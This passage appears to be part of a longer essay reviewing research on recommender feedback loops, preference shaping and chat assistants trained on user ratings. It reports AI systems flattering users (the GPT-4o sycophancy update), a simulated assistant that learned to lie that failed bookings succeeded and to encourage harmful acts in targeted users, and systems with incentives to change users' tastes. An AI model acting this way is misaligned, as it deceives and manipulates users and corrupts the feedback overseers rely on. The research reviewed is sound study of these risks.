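Because the platform assigned the groups at random, the campaign very probably caused the increase in use. It is harder to show that this happened because the ranking learned. Luo and colleagues' main evidence is that the platform recommended a different mix of videos to the treatment group, both during the campaign and for eight weeks afterwards. Gaming videos rose from 3.92% to 4.07% of the feed, a relative increase of about 3.9%. The share of anime also grew, while the shares of books, current affairs and cars fell. Categories that had been common in celebrity fans' feeds before the campaign generally gained more.

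The researchers weighed several other explanations:

- Novelty or persuasion. People might have enjoyed the reminders themselves, or come to value late-night entertainment more. Luo and colleagues would expect such effects to fade soon after the campaign and to leave unrelated categories alone.

- Advertising. The reminders might have made people keener on celebrities. In that case, people should have become more likely to play the celebrity-related videos they were offered. They did become more likely to play what the platform recommended, but in almost every category, with no detectable link to celebrity content. Luo and colleagues infer that the ranking got better at picking videos within each category.

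- Attachment to the platform. A friendly message might have made people like the whole app more. Time spent on live streams did not change, however, which counts against this.

These tests make learning plausible, but some of the results fit it poorly. The share of celebrity entertainment rose by only 1.5% during the campaign and 0.6% afterwards, much less than the share of gaming videos, which the campaign did not promote. If the ranking had learned of a hidden interest in celebrities, celebrity entertainment should have been among the categories that grew most. Luo and colleagues also expected the share of celebrity videos to rise most among people who had previously seen a moderate number of them. The estimates followed that pattern, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant.

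Habit is also a possible explanation, since someone who stays up late one week may do so again the next. The platform's scores take the time of day into account, so if night-time feeds contain more gaming and anime, extra night-time viewing would change the daily mix even if the ranking had learned nothing new about users' tastes. A direct test would be to stop the ranking from learning from the responses of a random half of the treatment group and check whether their use still rose.

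If the ranking did learn, it learned something the campaign's designers had not intended. Someone who watches a reminder because they like the actor can leave the same viewing record as someone who watches it and decides to sleep. The ranking can use that record to predict engagement, but the record does not include the video's purpose.

### Earlier theory

Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt had described such loops in simulations years before, in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*. They compared systems trained once with systems that kept retraining on choices they had influenced. Each simulated community had 100 users with fixed tastes, who favoured items near the top of the list. After a single round of training, users' behaviour became slightly more alike than ideal recommendations would have made it, then recovered. With repeated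 training, this excess similarity kept growing. The users who benefited least from the recommendations tended to be those whose behaviour had converged most with that of similar users.

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, asked when a loop collapses to a few items. Their model adds a change in the user, whose interest in an item moves each time the system shows it:

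New interest = old interest + δ after a click, or old interest − δ without one

The chance of a click rises with interest, so if δ is positive and an item starts out more likely than not to get a click, interest in it tends to grow, which makes the next click more likely. In a simulation with 100 items, shown five at a time, every system except one that recommended at random soon narrowed its recommendations to the five items in which interest grew most.

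A system that knew the user's interests exactly collapsed faster than ones that had to learn them from clicks. Adding a little random noise to its choices sped up the collapse, because the noise helped it find items in which the user's interest could grow faster, but more noise slowed the collapse. The best remedies were continuous random exploration and a steady supply of new items, so that the system did not have to keep showing the same ones. The collapse depends on the assumption that clicking increases interest, which Jiang and colleagues did not test on real people.

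In *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) ran newer simulations starting from the records of 1,021 Amazon customers and 366 users of the music site Last.fm. At the end of the simulations, users who followed recommendations more often could appear to have more varied consumption than others, but each user's consumption became less varied over time under every system tested. The simulated users' own habits may be partly responsible, since how often they followed recommendations had little effect on the long-term trend. When they chose for themselves, 40% of the items they considered came from what they had consumed most. Netflix's experiment with an updated recommender showed that real recommenders don't always narrow consumption.

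### Different hits from the same songs

A feedback loop can also involve a whole audience, when one person's choices change what the next person sees. On a real platform, researchers can observe only one history, so they cannot tell whether a hit would have succeeded anyway. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) reported an experiment that created several histories at once.

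Their website, Music Lab, offered 48 songs by unknown bands to 14,341 people, most of whom came from a site for teenagers. Visitors could listen to songs, rate them and download them. Some saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers randomly divided the others among eight "worlds", where visitors also saw how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. All songs began with zero downloads.

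In the first experiment, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. In the second, they appeared in a single column, sorted by downloads in the eight worlds and in random order for everyone else. The figures below come from *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* (Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues, 2012), which reanalysed the data. Inequality ranges from 0, when all songs are equally popular, to 1. The "gap between worlds" is the average difference in a song's share of downloads from one world to another. For visitors who saw no counts, it is the average difference between random subgroups.

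| Experiment | Inequality, no counts | Inequality, with counts | Gap, no counts | Gap, with counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random grid | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.5 points | 0.8 points |
| Single column | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.4 points | 1.3 points |

With 48 songs, the average share is only 2.1%, so a gap of 1.3 percentage points is large. Similar groups of people, choosing freely from the same songs, produced different hits. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. Ranking the songs by popularity seems to have strengthened the effect, although the change from a grid to a column may also have contributed.

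Krumme and colleagues found that other people's downloads affected which songs visitors tried, but not whether they downloaded a song after hearing it. The ranking thus affected which songs people heard, but they judged those songs fairly independently. In a simulation of a much longer experiment, downloads rose from about 39 to 51 per 100 listens because more people found the better songs. The songs' popularity also became more unequal.

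A follow-up, *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), tested whether people's judgement could correct a false ranking. The researchers reversed the songs' true popularity, then let 12,207 people choose songs. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. The very best songs eventually recovered, but people downloaded fewer songs overall.

### How creators respond

The 48 songs in Music Lab never changed, but creators on a video platform see which videos find an audience and can adapt, so the ranking also affects what users can choose from later. Chaney and her co-authors noted that companies such as Amazon and Netflix were already using data on customers' behaviour to decide what to produce.

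An ordinary experiment cannot measure this, because both groups of users draw on the same videos. In *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (2023), Su, Wang and colleagues at Google therefore divided the videos as well as the users of a short-video platform with billions of users. For example, 5% of users might see only a particular 5% of the videos. They often kept all of a creator's videos in the same group.

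The control group had the usual ranking. In the other group, the platform reserved some places for new or little-seen videos. Once a video had received enough positive responses, it lost its access to these places and had to compete normally. Su and colleagues counted only the responses that came afterwards:

| Positive responses after leaving the reserved places | Change in the number of videos reaching this level |
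|---|---|
| More than 100 in a week | +119.4% |
| More than 1,000 in a week | +58.5% |
| More than 10,000 in three months | +48.2% |
| More than 10 million in three months | +53.8% |

The usual ranking had evidently missed many videos that people would like, including some potential hits. The gap between the groups also widened over time, because creators who benefited from the reserved places made more videos that found an audience. *Fresh Content Needs More Attention* (2023) describes a similar one-month experiment, in which creators uploaded more when new videos had their own route into the feed.

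These results show that creators respond to exposure. They are weaker evidence for Clementson's claim that people learn from ranking which kinds of messages to post, because the experiments measured the number of videos, not changes in their tone or accuracy.

### Exploration

The main way to break a loop is exploration, which means showing some lower-scored items to learn how people respond. In the news and music example, the company could reserve two of every 100 places for music. If the user really does click on only 40% of music videos, the company loses 0.2 clicks per 100 videos. If the true figure is 60%, the ranking can eventually gain 10 clicks per 100. A feed of 400 videos a day would take about a week to show the 50 or so music videos needed to overturn the old estimate.

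The ranking has to keep exploring after the mistake is corrected. Once it shows only music, it gets no more evidence about the user's interest in news, so it would not adjust if the user became more interested in politics before an election. If Luo and colleagues are right, the sleep reminders caused a single brief period of exploration, which would not prevent the next mistake from lasting.

Companies have a reason to explore too little, because the losses come immediately and the benefits later. *Fresh Content Needs More Attention* reports a slight fall in time on the platform. Choosing items at random can also be wasteful in a large catalogue. *From Waste to Discovery* (2026) describes tests on the feed of the Chinese shopping app Taobao, where adding random unfamiliar items brought no significant benefit. Reusing items that had scored highly but never reached the screen worked better,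 and raised the number of categories people discovered by 3.47%.

That method can correct only some mistakes. In the example, music was a close second to news, so it would probably be shown, but a topic with an estimate of 0.05 would not be, even if the user would love it. Random exploration is less efficient, but it can show any item, whatever its score.

Chaney and her co-authors suggested weighting past choices to account for what the system had shown. In their preliminary tests, this made behaviour less uniform and recommendations more useful. But if a ranking has never shown a user any music, there are no responses to music to reweight.

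Testing how well a remedy works is also difficult. *Breaking the Loop* (2026), which compared six remedies on the YouTube Music homepage, explains that when new items get more exposure, other parts of the system adapt and may amplify or cancel the effect. A large ranking model also needs more data than a small experimental group can supply, so researchers cannot easily train a separate model on only that group's choices.

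## Do recommendations change what people want?

Luo and colleagues explained the lasting effect of the sleep reminders by a change in the ranking. A lasting effect could also come from a change in the user. Suppose a feed keeps showing sailing videos to someone who has never watched one, and a month later this person watches most of them. Three different things could have happened:

- Learning. The person found out that sailing videos exist and are better than they look. They would have enjoyed them all along.
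- Habit. The person plays one each evening because they did so the evening before, perhaps while wishing they were reading a book.
- A change of taste or opinion. The person now cares about sailing, and a month ago the same videos would have bored them.

Learning, habit and changes of taste produce the same engagement record, but they affect selection-based oversight differently. Learning usually makes a user's choices a better check on the system, because the user knows more about the options. Habit makes those choices a worse check, because they no longer show what the user wants. But the user still has a standard by which to object, and can mute the subject or delete the app. A change of taste alters that standard. If a feed makes people angrier and then shows them angry posts, their approval is sincere but is weak evidence that the feed has served them well.

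Preference shaping is a lasting change in people's tastes, habits or opinions caused by what the system shows them. It isn't necessarily harmful. Good teachers, for example, shape their students' preferences on purpose.

### Learning about films

In *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, Aridor, Kluver and colleagues (2022) tried to separate the effect of learning about a film from the effect of mere exposure to it. In a field experiment, they followed 1,006 users of MovieLens, a non-commercial film site, for about six months in 2021. For each user, they randomly divided the 750 unseen films with the highest predicted ratings into three sets of 250. Only films from the first set could appear among the eight "top picks" on the user's home page, each with a predicted rating. Films from the second set appeared only in a survey, which showed a title and a poster and asked how much the user expected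 to like the film. The third set was a control.

Users watched 1.2% of the control films, 1.4% of the films they saw only in the survey, and 3.0% of the recommended films. A place on the home page probably attracts more attention than a line in a survey, so information may not explain all of the difference between the survey-only and recommended films.

The survey also covered some of the recommended films, and the answers suggest that users learned from the recommendations. When they had been unsure about a film, recommending it made them surer and moved their expected rating towards the site's prediction. Recommendations also raised the chance that they would open a film's details page from 1.2% to 5.7%. Watching a film changed what they expected of similar films, but a recommendation alone did not. *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations* (Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026),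 a later version of the study, adds that recommendations had the strongest effect on less experienced users, who have the most to learn.

These are all changes in beliefs about particular films. The experiment did not test whether anyone came to like a different kind of film. MovieLens also sells nothing, so it had no reason to mislead its users.

### False predictions

In *Is seeing believing?*, Cosley, Lam and colleagues (2003) asked people to re-rate films they had rated before. When the screen showed no prediction, people mostly repeated their old ratings. When it showed a deliberately wrong prediction, one point above or below the old rating, their new ratings moved toward it.

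People may have forgotten how much they liked those films. So in *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?* (2013), Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues had people rate things they had just seen for the first time. Their 2011 workshop paper, *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects*, details three experiments.

| What people rated, out of 5 | People | False prediction | Effect on their ratings |
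|---|---|---|---|
| One sitcom episode, the same for everyone | 206 | 1.5 or 4.5 | Averages of 2.78 and 3.48, a gap of 0.71 s.d. |
| A TV episode chosen by a real recommender | 197 | 1.5 points below or above the real prediction | A gap of 0.52 points, or 0.53 s.d. |
| 40 jokes | 61 | Up to 1.5 points below or above the real prediction | A shift of 0.35 points per point of distortion |

These are fairly large effects, but they are probably not changes of taste. In the sitcom experiment, it made no detectable difference whether people saw the prediction before or after the episode. A prediction shown afterwards can't have changed how much people enjoyed watching the episode, but it can change the rating they give, an effect known as anchoring. The gap also shrank to 0.25 points, too small to distinguish from chance, when the researchers described the system as being in early development. With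 only about 30 people in each group, a modest effect could have gone undetected. All the ratings came soon after the viewing, so nobody knows how long the shift lasted.

Anchoring still weakens ratings as a check. Suppose someone would give a film 3 stars on their own, but the system displays a prediction of 4. If the pull is as strong as the one measured for jokes, the person gives 3.35. The system's error then appears to be 0.65 instead of 1, and the system learns from the inflated rating. Cosley and colleagues found that users can detect a system that manipulates its predictions, which offers some protection. Anchoring may also explain part of the MovieLens result, because it too would move people's expectations towards the number on the screen.

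### Why a system might gain from changing its users

In the earlier example of news and music, the user's tastes were fixed and the ranking's estimates of them were wrong. In this example, the estimates are correct but the tastes can change. A user engages with item A at a rate of 0.5 and with item B at a rate of 0.4, but after ten showings of B, the rate for B rises to 0.8 and stays there.

A system that maximizes the next response always shows A. A system that maximizes total responses over *T* showings compares 0.5*T* from always showing A with 10 × 0.4 + (*T* − 10) × 0.8 from always showing the alternative.

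| Showings | Total responses if it shows A | Total responses if it shows B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 4 |
| 13 | 6.5 | 6.4 |
| 14 | 7 | 7.2 |
| 100 | 50 | 76 |

Showing B loses one response in total over the first ten showings, then gains 0.3 with each later one. Starting with B therefore yields more responses overall if there are more than 13 showings. Many systems have no fixed end point and instead discount later responses, so that each counts for a little less than the one before. In those systems, starting with B is better if each response counts for more than about 87% of the previous one.

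The system can find this strategy without any concept of taste. It only needs data in which people who saw a lot of B early on engaged more later. The engagement totals are also the same whether the ten showings taught the user something, formed a habit or changed a taste, so a company couldn't use them to prevent only the changes in taste.

### Simulated users

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) call an incentive present if a behaviour would improve the system's score, revealed if training tends to lead the system to that behaviour, and pursued if the system behaves that way. Training a system only on the next response is supposed to keep any incentive to change users' preferences hidden, meaning present but not revealed.

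The researchers tested this with a simple game. In each round, the system can take an extra 0.5 points, but it then loses 1 point in the next round. A system that maximises only its score in the current round should always take the points, and with ordinary training it did. The researchers then added population-based training, in which many copies train side by side and the best ones regularly replace the worst. With this change, the systems often gave up the 0.5 points to avoid the later loss. Q-learning, another common method, produced the same far-sighted behaviour in three of five runs without any competition between copies. A company that tries to build a ranking system that optimises only for immediate results might therefore get one that also optimises for later ones.

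Krueger and his co-authors also simulated a news service. They assumed that putting a topic at the top always increases the reader's interest in it, and that readers who like the top article come back more often. With population-based training, click predictions improved sooner, but readers' interests also changed faster and further. Interests changed more than they did without it at the same level of accuracy, but only when the system was right more than 60% of the time. The researchers tried to keep each copy of the system from benefiting from its own earlier influence by repeatedly moving it to a different group of users. This worked in the simple game but not in the news service.

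*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes penalizing recommender systems for shifting users' preferences. In its simulation, each user's preferences are a point on a circle, and users drift towards wanting what they expect the feed to offer. At two points on the circle, users choose more predictably, which makes them easier to satisfy. The paper compares three feeds, judging each feed's items by users' current preferences, their initial preferences, and the preferences they would have developed with a random feed.

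| Feed | Current preferences (engagement) | Original preferences | Preferences after a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizes the next response | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Maximizes the long-run total | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Maximizes the long-run total with the penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-run feed got the most engagement by moving users to an easy position, where they enjoyed items they would not have wanted originally. The short-sighted feed moved them in the same direction, but less far. The penalized feed maximizes the sum of all three columns. An item that users like only because the feed has changed them scores high in the first column and low in the other two. With the penalty, engagement was 30% lower than in the long-run feed.

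A real company can't observe preferences, so Carroll and his co-authors suggest training a model on past feeds and choices to predict how people would change under a new ranking before anyone sees it. In the simulation, these predictions were good enough to tell the penalized feed from the unpenalized one. But the method relies on an assumption about how preferences lead to choices, and a random feed is a debatable baseline. If a good recommendation led someone to discover a love of chess, that change would count as a deviation from the baseline. They accept that the penalty will sometimes discourage harmless changes.

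Neither simulation is evidence that deployed feeds change people's tastes to raise engagement. Krueger and colleagues programmed the tastes of their simulated readers to shift, and Carroll and colleagues say they chose a set-up in which the system would act on its incentive to change tastes. Carroll and colleagues also say nobody has measured how much manipulative influence occurs in practice.

### What companies train for

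At least one condition for such behaviour holds, because companies now train rankings on later responses as well as the next one. *RecoMind* (2025) describes a test on 40 million users of a video platform that compared a ranking trained to maximize the next response with one trained by reinforcement learning on the whole session. The second increased the number of videos people watched for at least ten seconds by 15.81%. One session seems too short to change many tastes, so a better ordering of the videos is a more likely explanation.

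Optimizing for longer horizons has brought smaller gains. A system trained on the long-term relationship between viewers and creators raised watch time on the Chinese video app Kuaishou by 0.131% and weekly retention by 0.021%, according to *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025). *Impatient Bandits* (2025) reports a live test of a system that recommended new shows based on how much people were predicted to listen to them over 60 days. The system appears to have worked by finding shows that people would keep listening to, which doesn't require changing what they want.

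Pinterest comes closer to trying to build habits. Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, studied people who had used the site on at most one day a week for two weeks. Over the next two weeks, about 4% of them used it on at least three days a week. The researchers looked for behaviour that preceded this change, such as saving posts and exploring a subject in depth, and trained the ranking to encourage it. In live tests, engagement and retention rose, and Pinterest now uses the method in its home feed, search and notifications. The higher retention could reflect stronger habits or a more useful site. The researchers say full reinforcement learning remains difficult in production because it needs a lot of data and has to choose among a huge number of items.

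None of these tests measured what users wanted before and after. Neither do most long-running experiments, according to *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which reports the conclusions of a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Platforms care about results over quarters or years, but their tests typically last three days to three months. The experts thought effects rarely change direction over time, and at Netflix, decisions after two weeks would have matched decisions after two months in 95% of 200 tests.

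The exceptions often involve the quality of what people see. When Facebook stopped demoting clickbait and similar material for a random group of users, their activity was higher after a month but lower after two years. When YouTube demoted "trashy" videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but had overtaken the comparison group's by three months. People seem to learn slowly whether a service is worth their time, so optimizing over a longer horizon can also protect them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point in theory. A longer horizon gives a system more ways to influence people and more time to benefit from doing so, but it also takes in delayed effects, such as lost trust, that a short horizon leaves out.

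A company's testing routine might reveal an incentive that stays hidden in the ranking's own training. Large platforms run 10,000 or more experiments a year and tend to keep the changes that raise their metrics, much as population-based training keeps the most successful copies. If a change raises those metrics by making users easier to please, the company could adopt it without anyone knowing why it worked. This is a conjecture. Most tests end within two weeks, so gradual changes in taste would seldom have time to affect the result.

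A ranking can also change people even when the change doesn't increase engagement. Switching on X's algorithm changed some opinions, but nothing in that experiment suggests that the algorithm promoted activists because doing so would change people's minds.

### Which preferences should count

If a system has changed what someone wants, it is no longer obvious whether it should seek the approval of the person before or after the change. Carroll, Foote and their co-authors imagine Alice, who asks an AI assistant to refuse any future request she makes for unhealthy food, and later tells it to ignore that and order a burger. If the assistant refuses, it overrides what she wants now that she is hungry, but if it complies, her earlier instruction was worthless. Suppose the assistant has meanwhile talked her out of her health worries because satisfied users give better ratings. She is then truly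 content, though her earlier self would have been horrified.

To make the problem precise, the researchers let the function that scores outcomes change along with the person. In their main example, a system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. He currently rates this at −100, but once it has turned him into a conspiracy theorist, he rates each further exposure at +100. If each exposure is scored by Bob's view at the time, *T* exposures are worth −100 + 100(*T* − 1), which is positive from the third onwards. The best policy is then to convert him. Reinforcement learning on engagement implicitly uses this rule, because each click reflects the user's preferences when they click.

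The researchers compared eight possible rules and found a flaw in every one.

| Whose judgement counts | Main problem |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | It can pay to change the person |
| The person at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing |
| The person at the start | Blocks real changes of mind, and can leave the person miserable |
| The person as they would have become without the system | Gives up on helping people improve on that path, and can still cause unwanted influence |
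| The person at each moment, but the system may not alter how they develop | Often leaves doing nothing as the only option |
| The person at the next moment only | Still allows influence that pays at once, such as clickbait, and makes the system less capable |
| One version of the person, chosen as the correct one | Somebody has to choose |
| Every version the person could become, each of which must be at least as well off as if the system did nothing | May also leave doing nothing as the only option |

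Keeping to what people wanted at the start can harm them. The researchers adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, about a man whose great ambition is to be a poet and who would hate the life once he had it. A system that followed his original ambition would push him into that life and keep him there. If Bob were already a conspiracy theorist when the system first learned his preferences, the same rule would keep him one, even if he later began to have doubts.

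The penalty from the 2022 simulation combines the first, third and fourth rules in the table, using a random feed to represent having no recommendation system. Combining the rules avoids relying on any one of them, but someone still has to decide how much weight each gets.

Mathematics can't determine the right choice, because the same scores can describe someone being corrupted or educated. If the conspiracy theories were instead difficult music that a listener dislikes at first and later loves, the influence would seem welcome, though every score would be the same. The two cases differ in how the change came about and whether it involved deception, which the scores don't show. Carroll and colleagues doubt that there is a single correct rule, but they point out that people without one still manage to help friends whose wishes change.

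## Chat assistants trained on user ratings

Companies do train chat assistants on users' ratings, although the assistant that talks Alice out of her health worries to get better ratings is imaginary. Because an assistant writes its own answers instead of choosing among existing items as a feed does, training on approval changes the answers themselves as well as which ones people see.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

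ChatGPT users can rate answers with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and made it noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it agreed with people or flattered them when it should not have. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

A longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains how the update went wrong. During reinforcement learning, several reward signals score the model's answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover qualities such as correctness, safety and appeal to users. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

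An invented example shows how that can happen. An honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.6 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. If ratings count for 20% of the total, the honest answer wins by 0.76 to 0.58. If they count for 60%, the flattering answer wins by 0.74 to 0.68. As with the two posts on X, changing the weight reverses the order even though users' reactions stay the same.

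Before the launch, OpenAI tested the new model with a small number of users. Such tests compare ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, and the results were favourable. The company's other tests also looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve launches tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because the users who tried it had responded well.

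The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI responded by changing the model's standing instructions on Sunday. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

The trial with users was a poor safeguard because it relied on much the same evidence as the training. A model trained to earn thumbs-ups will tend to do well in a test that counts them. But we don't know how much of the damage came from the ratings, because the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment.

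Users also helped expose the problem. OpenAI was monitoring their feedback after the launch, and in its first statement it thanked those who had spoken up. Users can explain what is wrong with an answer in a written complaint, which they can't do with a thumbs-down.

### Training on simulated approval

Months before the update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested how far this kind of training could go. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already been through safety training. It talked to users simulated by other AI models, which gave it good or bad ratings. The researchers trained it on those ratings, then repeated the process with each new version.

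In one setting, users asked the assistant to book a trip, but the booking tool always failed. Users could not see the failure and tended to give bad ratings when the assistant admitted it. The assistant learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to ask whether the user really wanted to travel. In another setting, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and rated it well if it encouraged them. The chatbot learned to encourage them within a few rounds.

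Few real people would reward a therapist for that, so the researchers made only some users respond this way. Even when these were only 2% of users, the model learned to recognize them from their background information and encouraged them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. An average rating, or a test on typical users, would hardly show the problem. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed little change either.

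The remedies worked only partly. Adding ordinary safety examples did little, even when they made up to 75% of the training data. Having another AI model remove harmful conversations from the data often helped, but in the booking task the assistant replaced its lies with subtler attempts to talk users out of travelling.

No real person took part, and the researchers chose settings where they expected trouble, so the experiment shows that training on user approval can produce targeted manipulation, but not how often it does. It is also a concrete example of the incentive to influence users that simulations of feeds had suggested. Williams and colleagues expect paid raters to be harder to exploit than users, because the model usually knows nothing about the individual rater.

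### Do people prefer flattering answers?

Real people do seem to like agreement, at least when the alternative is criticism. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In one, 800 people discussed a quarrel from their own lives with an assistant that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. Those who got the endorsement felt 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship.

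Across the experiments, people rated the sycophantic answers 9% to 15% higher in quality and were about 13% more likely to say they would use the assistant again. Many described the sycophantic assistants as "objective" or "fair". Such ratings reward an answer for changing the rater's judgement.

The experiments had no neutral assistant, so people may have been avoiding disapproval more than seeking praise. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) included one in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. They had 500 people talk briefly to three unlabelled assistants, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging, and choose which to continue with. The sycophantic one received 54.6% of the choices, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose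 the challenging one more often cited objective advice. In a separate three-week study, people who used the sycophantic assistant ended up slightly less satisfied with their real social lives than those who used the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale).

More flattery doesn't always bring more approval. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave one model four sets of instructions and had 200 people each discuss political questions with one version. They separately tested whether each version would stick to correct answers when a simulated user kept pushing a wrong one.

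| Version | Correct answers after pressure |
|---|---|
| Told to put accuracy first | 81.9% |
| No special instructions | 59.6% |
| Told to be supportive | 44.7% |
| Told to agree | 8.7% |

People found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three. They rated those three about equally, even though some gave in much more easily than others. The instructions also changed the assistant's tone, so people may have objected more to how it disagreed than to the disagreement itself. In a second study, 198 people used the same four versions for feedback on their emails, and the final emails were about equally good across versions.

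*From Preference Data to Personalization*, by Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026), provides the strongest evidence against a general taste for flattery. It examined three large collections of human choices between AI answers. In Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote, voters preferred the more agreeable answer in 28.4% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 19.8%, a gap of 8.6 points. In the remaining pairs, the two answers were equally agreeable. The gap was 10.6 points in a collection from paid crowdworkers and only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which asked people in five countries and aimed to capture diverse values. Much of the preference was for agreement with valid claims.

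However, when users made invalid moral claims, including claims about their dealings with other people, the gap rose to 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena but was −2.3 in Community Alignment, a slight preference for less agreement. The effect of approval therefore seems to depend a lot on who gives it and what they think they are judging.

### How companies use ratings now

OpenAI kept using ratings after April 2025, but said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction, test for sycophancy before each launch, and be ready to block a model over its behaviour even when trials with users went well. OpenAI disclosed the weight of the ratings in neither of its accounts, so outsiders cannot calculate their influence as they can with X's published code. Little seems to be public about how the models of late 2026 use them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues studied open research data, which may differ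 from the private ratings of a company's own users.

Companies can also have another AI model score the answers, but this does not necessarily remove the problem. Bhattacharjee and her co-authors trained a small model with AI judges whose instructions stressed values such as empathy and supportiveness. The model agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than when the instructions played those values down. The researchers had picked values likely to have this effect. When they chose values at random, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it. Placing a profile of the user just before the question had a larger effect, raising inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 points across 14 models without further training.

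### Writing with suggestions

AI writing tools come closer to pure selection. The tool suggests the next few words, and the writer accepts them with a key press or ignores them.

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. One group wrote without help, and the others got suggestions from a version of GPT-3 that the researchers had instructed to argue either that social media is good for society or that it is bad.

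People using the tool wrote 63% of their sentences entirely themselves and accepted only 11.5% whole from it, yet they were about twice as likely as the unaided group to argue for the position its suggestions favored. In a survey afterwards, their own opinions were also closer to that position, by 0.22 s.d. for the positive version of the tool and 0.19 s.d. for the negative one. These shifts are larger than the 0.12 s.d. that Gauthier and colleagues found after seven weeks of X's algorithm, but the survey came minutes after the writing, so the shifts may not have lasted.

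People who finished in under 160 seconds followed the tool's opinion in their posts about twice as closely as people who took four to six minutes. The slower writers still shifted toward the tool's opinion, and because people chose their own pace, the difference does not prove that slowing down reduces the tool's influence.

A larger follow-up shows that refusing an AI writing assistant's suggestions is not enough to keep them from influencing a user's opinions. *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science Advances* in March 2026, reports two experiments with 2,582 people. In the first, on standardized tests in schools, opinions moved nearly half a point towards the tool's position on a five-point scale, according to *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important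 topics* (Dolan, 2026). Opinions also moved among the 30% or so of users who accepted none of the tool's words. They moved less among people who read the same arguments as a list before writing.

The second experiment measured each person's change directly, because the researchers had recorded people's opinions weeks earlier. Opinions on subjects such as the death penalty and fracking again moved towards the view in the tool's suggestions, while those of the unaided group did not. Telling people about the bias, either beforehand or afterwards, made no difference. About three quarters of those who got suggestions called them reasonable and balanced, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

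In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) looked for the reason by replaying writing sessions to 19 people who had just finished them and analysing the logs of 1,291 sessions. Suggestions often arrived before people had worked out what they thought. People then judged the suggestions instead of coming up with ideas, and built on what they had read. Topics the tool raised were more likely to appear in the finished text, even after the researchers accounted for words people had accepted directly. The writers felt fully in control because they could edit anything.

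All of these tools were deliberately one-sided, so an ordinary writing assistant would probably have a weaker effect. But the experiments show that selection has the same limit here as in feeds, because a person who keeps a proposal out of the text has still read it.

### Feeds and AI proposals compared

| | Feeds | AI proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Options | Dozens on the screen, all from an existing stock | Often only one, which the model has just written |
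| Time and stakes | Seconds, with little to lose | Seconds for a phrase in an email, hours for a contract or a large program, where a mistake can be costly |
| Checking the result | Viewers know whether they enjoyed a video, but not how months of videos affect them | Easy for some code, slow or impossible for much advice |
| Asking questions or writing an alternative | Mostly limited to searching, following and muting | People can ask for reasons, request changes or do the work themselves |
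| Choices as training data | Nearly always | Depends on the product and its settings |

By the earlier count, picking one post from 50 narrows the options by 5.6 bits, while accepting or rejecting a single proposal narrows them by at most one bit. Someone who only accepts or rejects proposals therefore has less say than someone scrolling through a feed. But a user who writes a detailed request has far more say, because the request determines what the model proposes.

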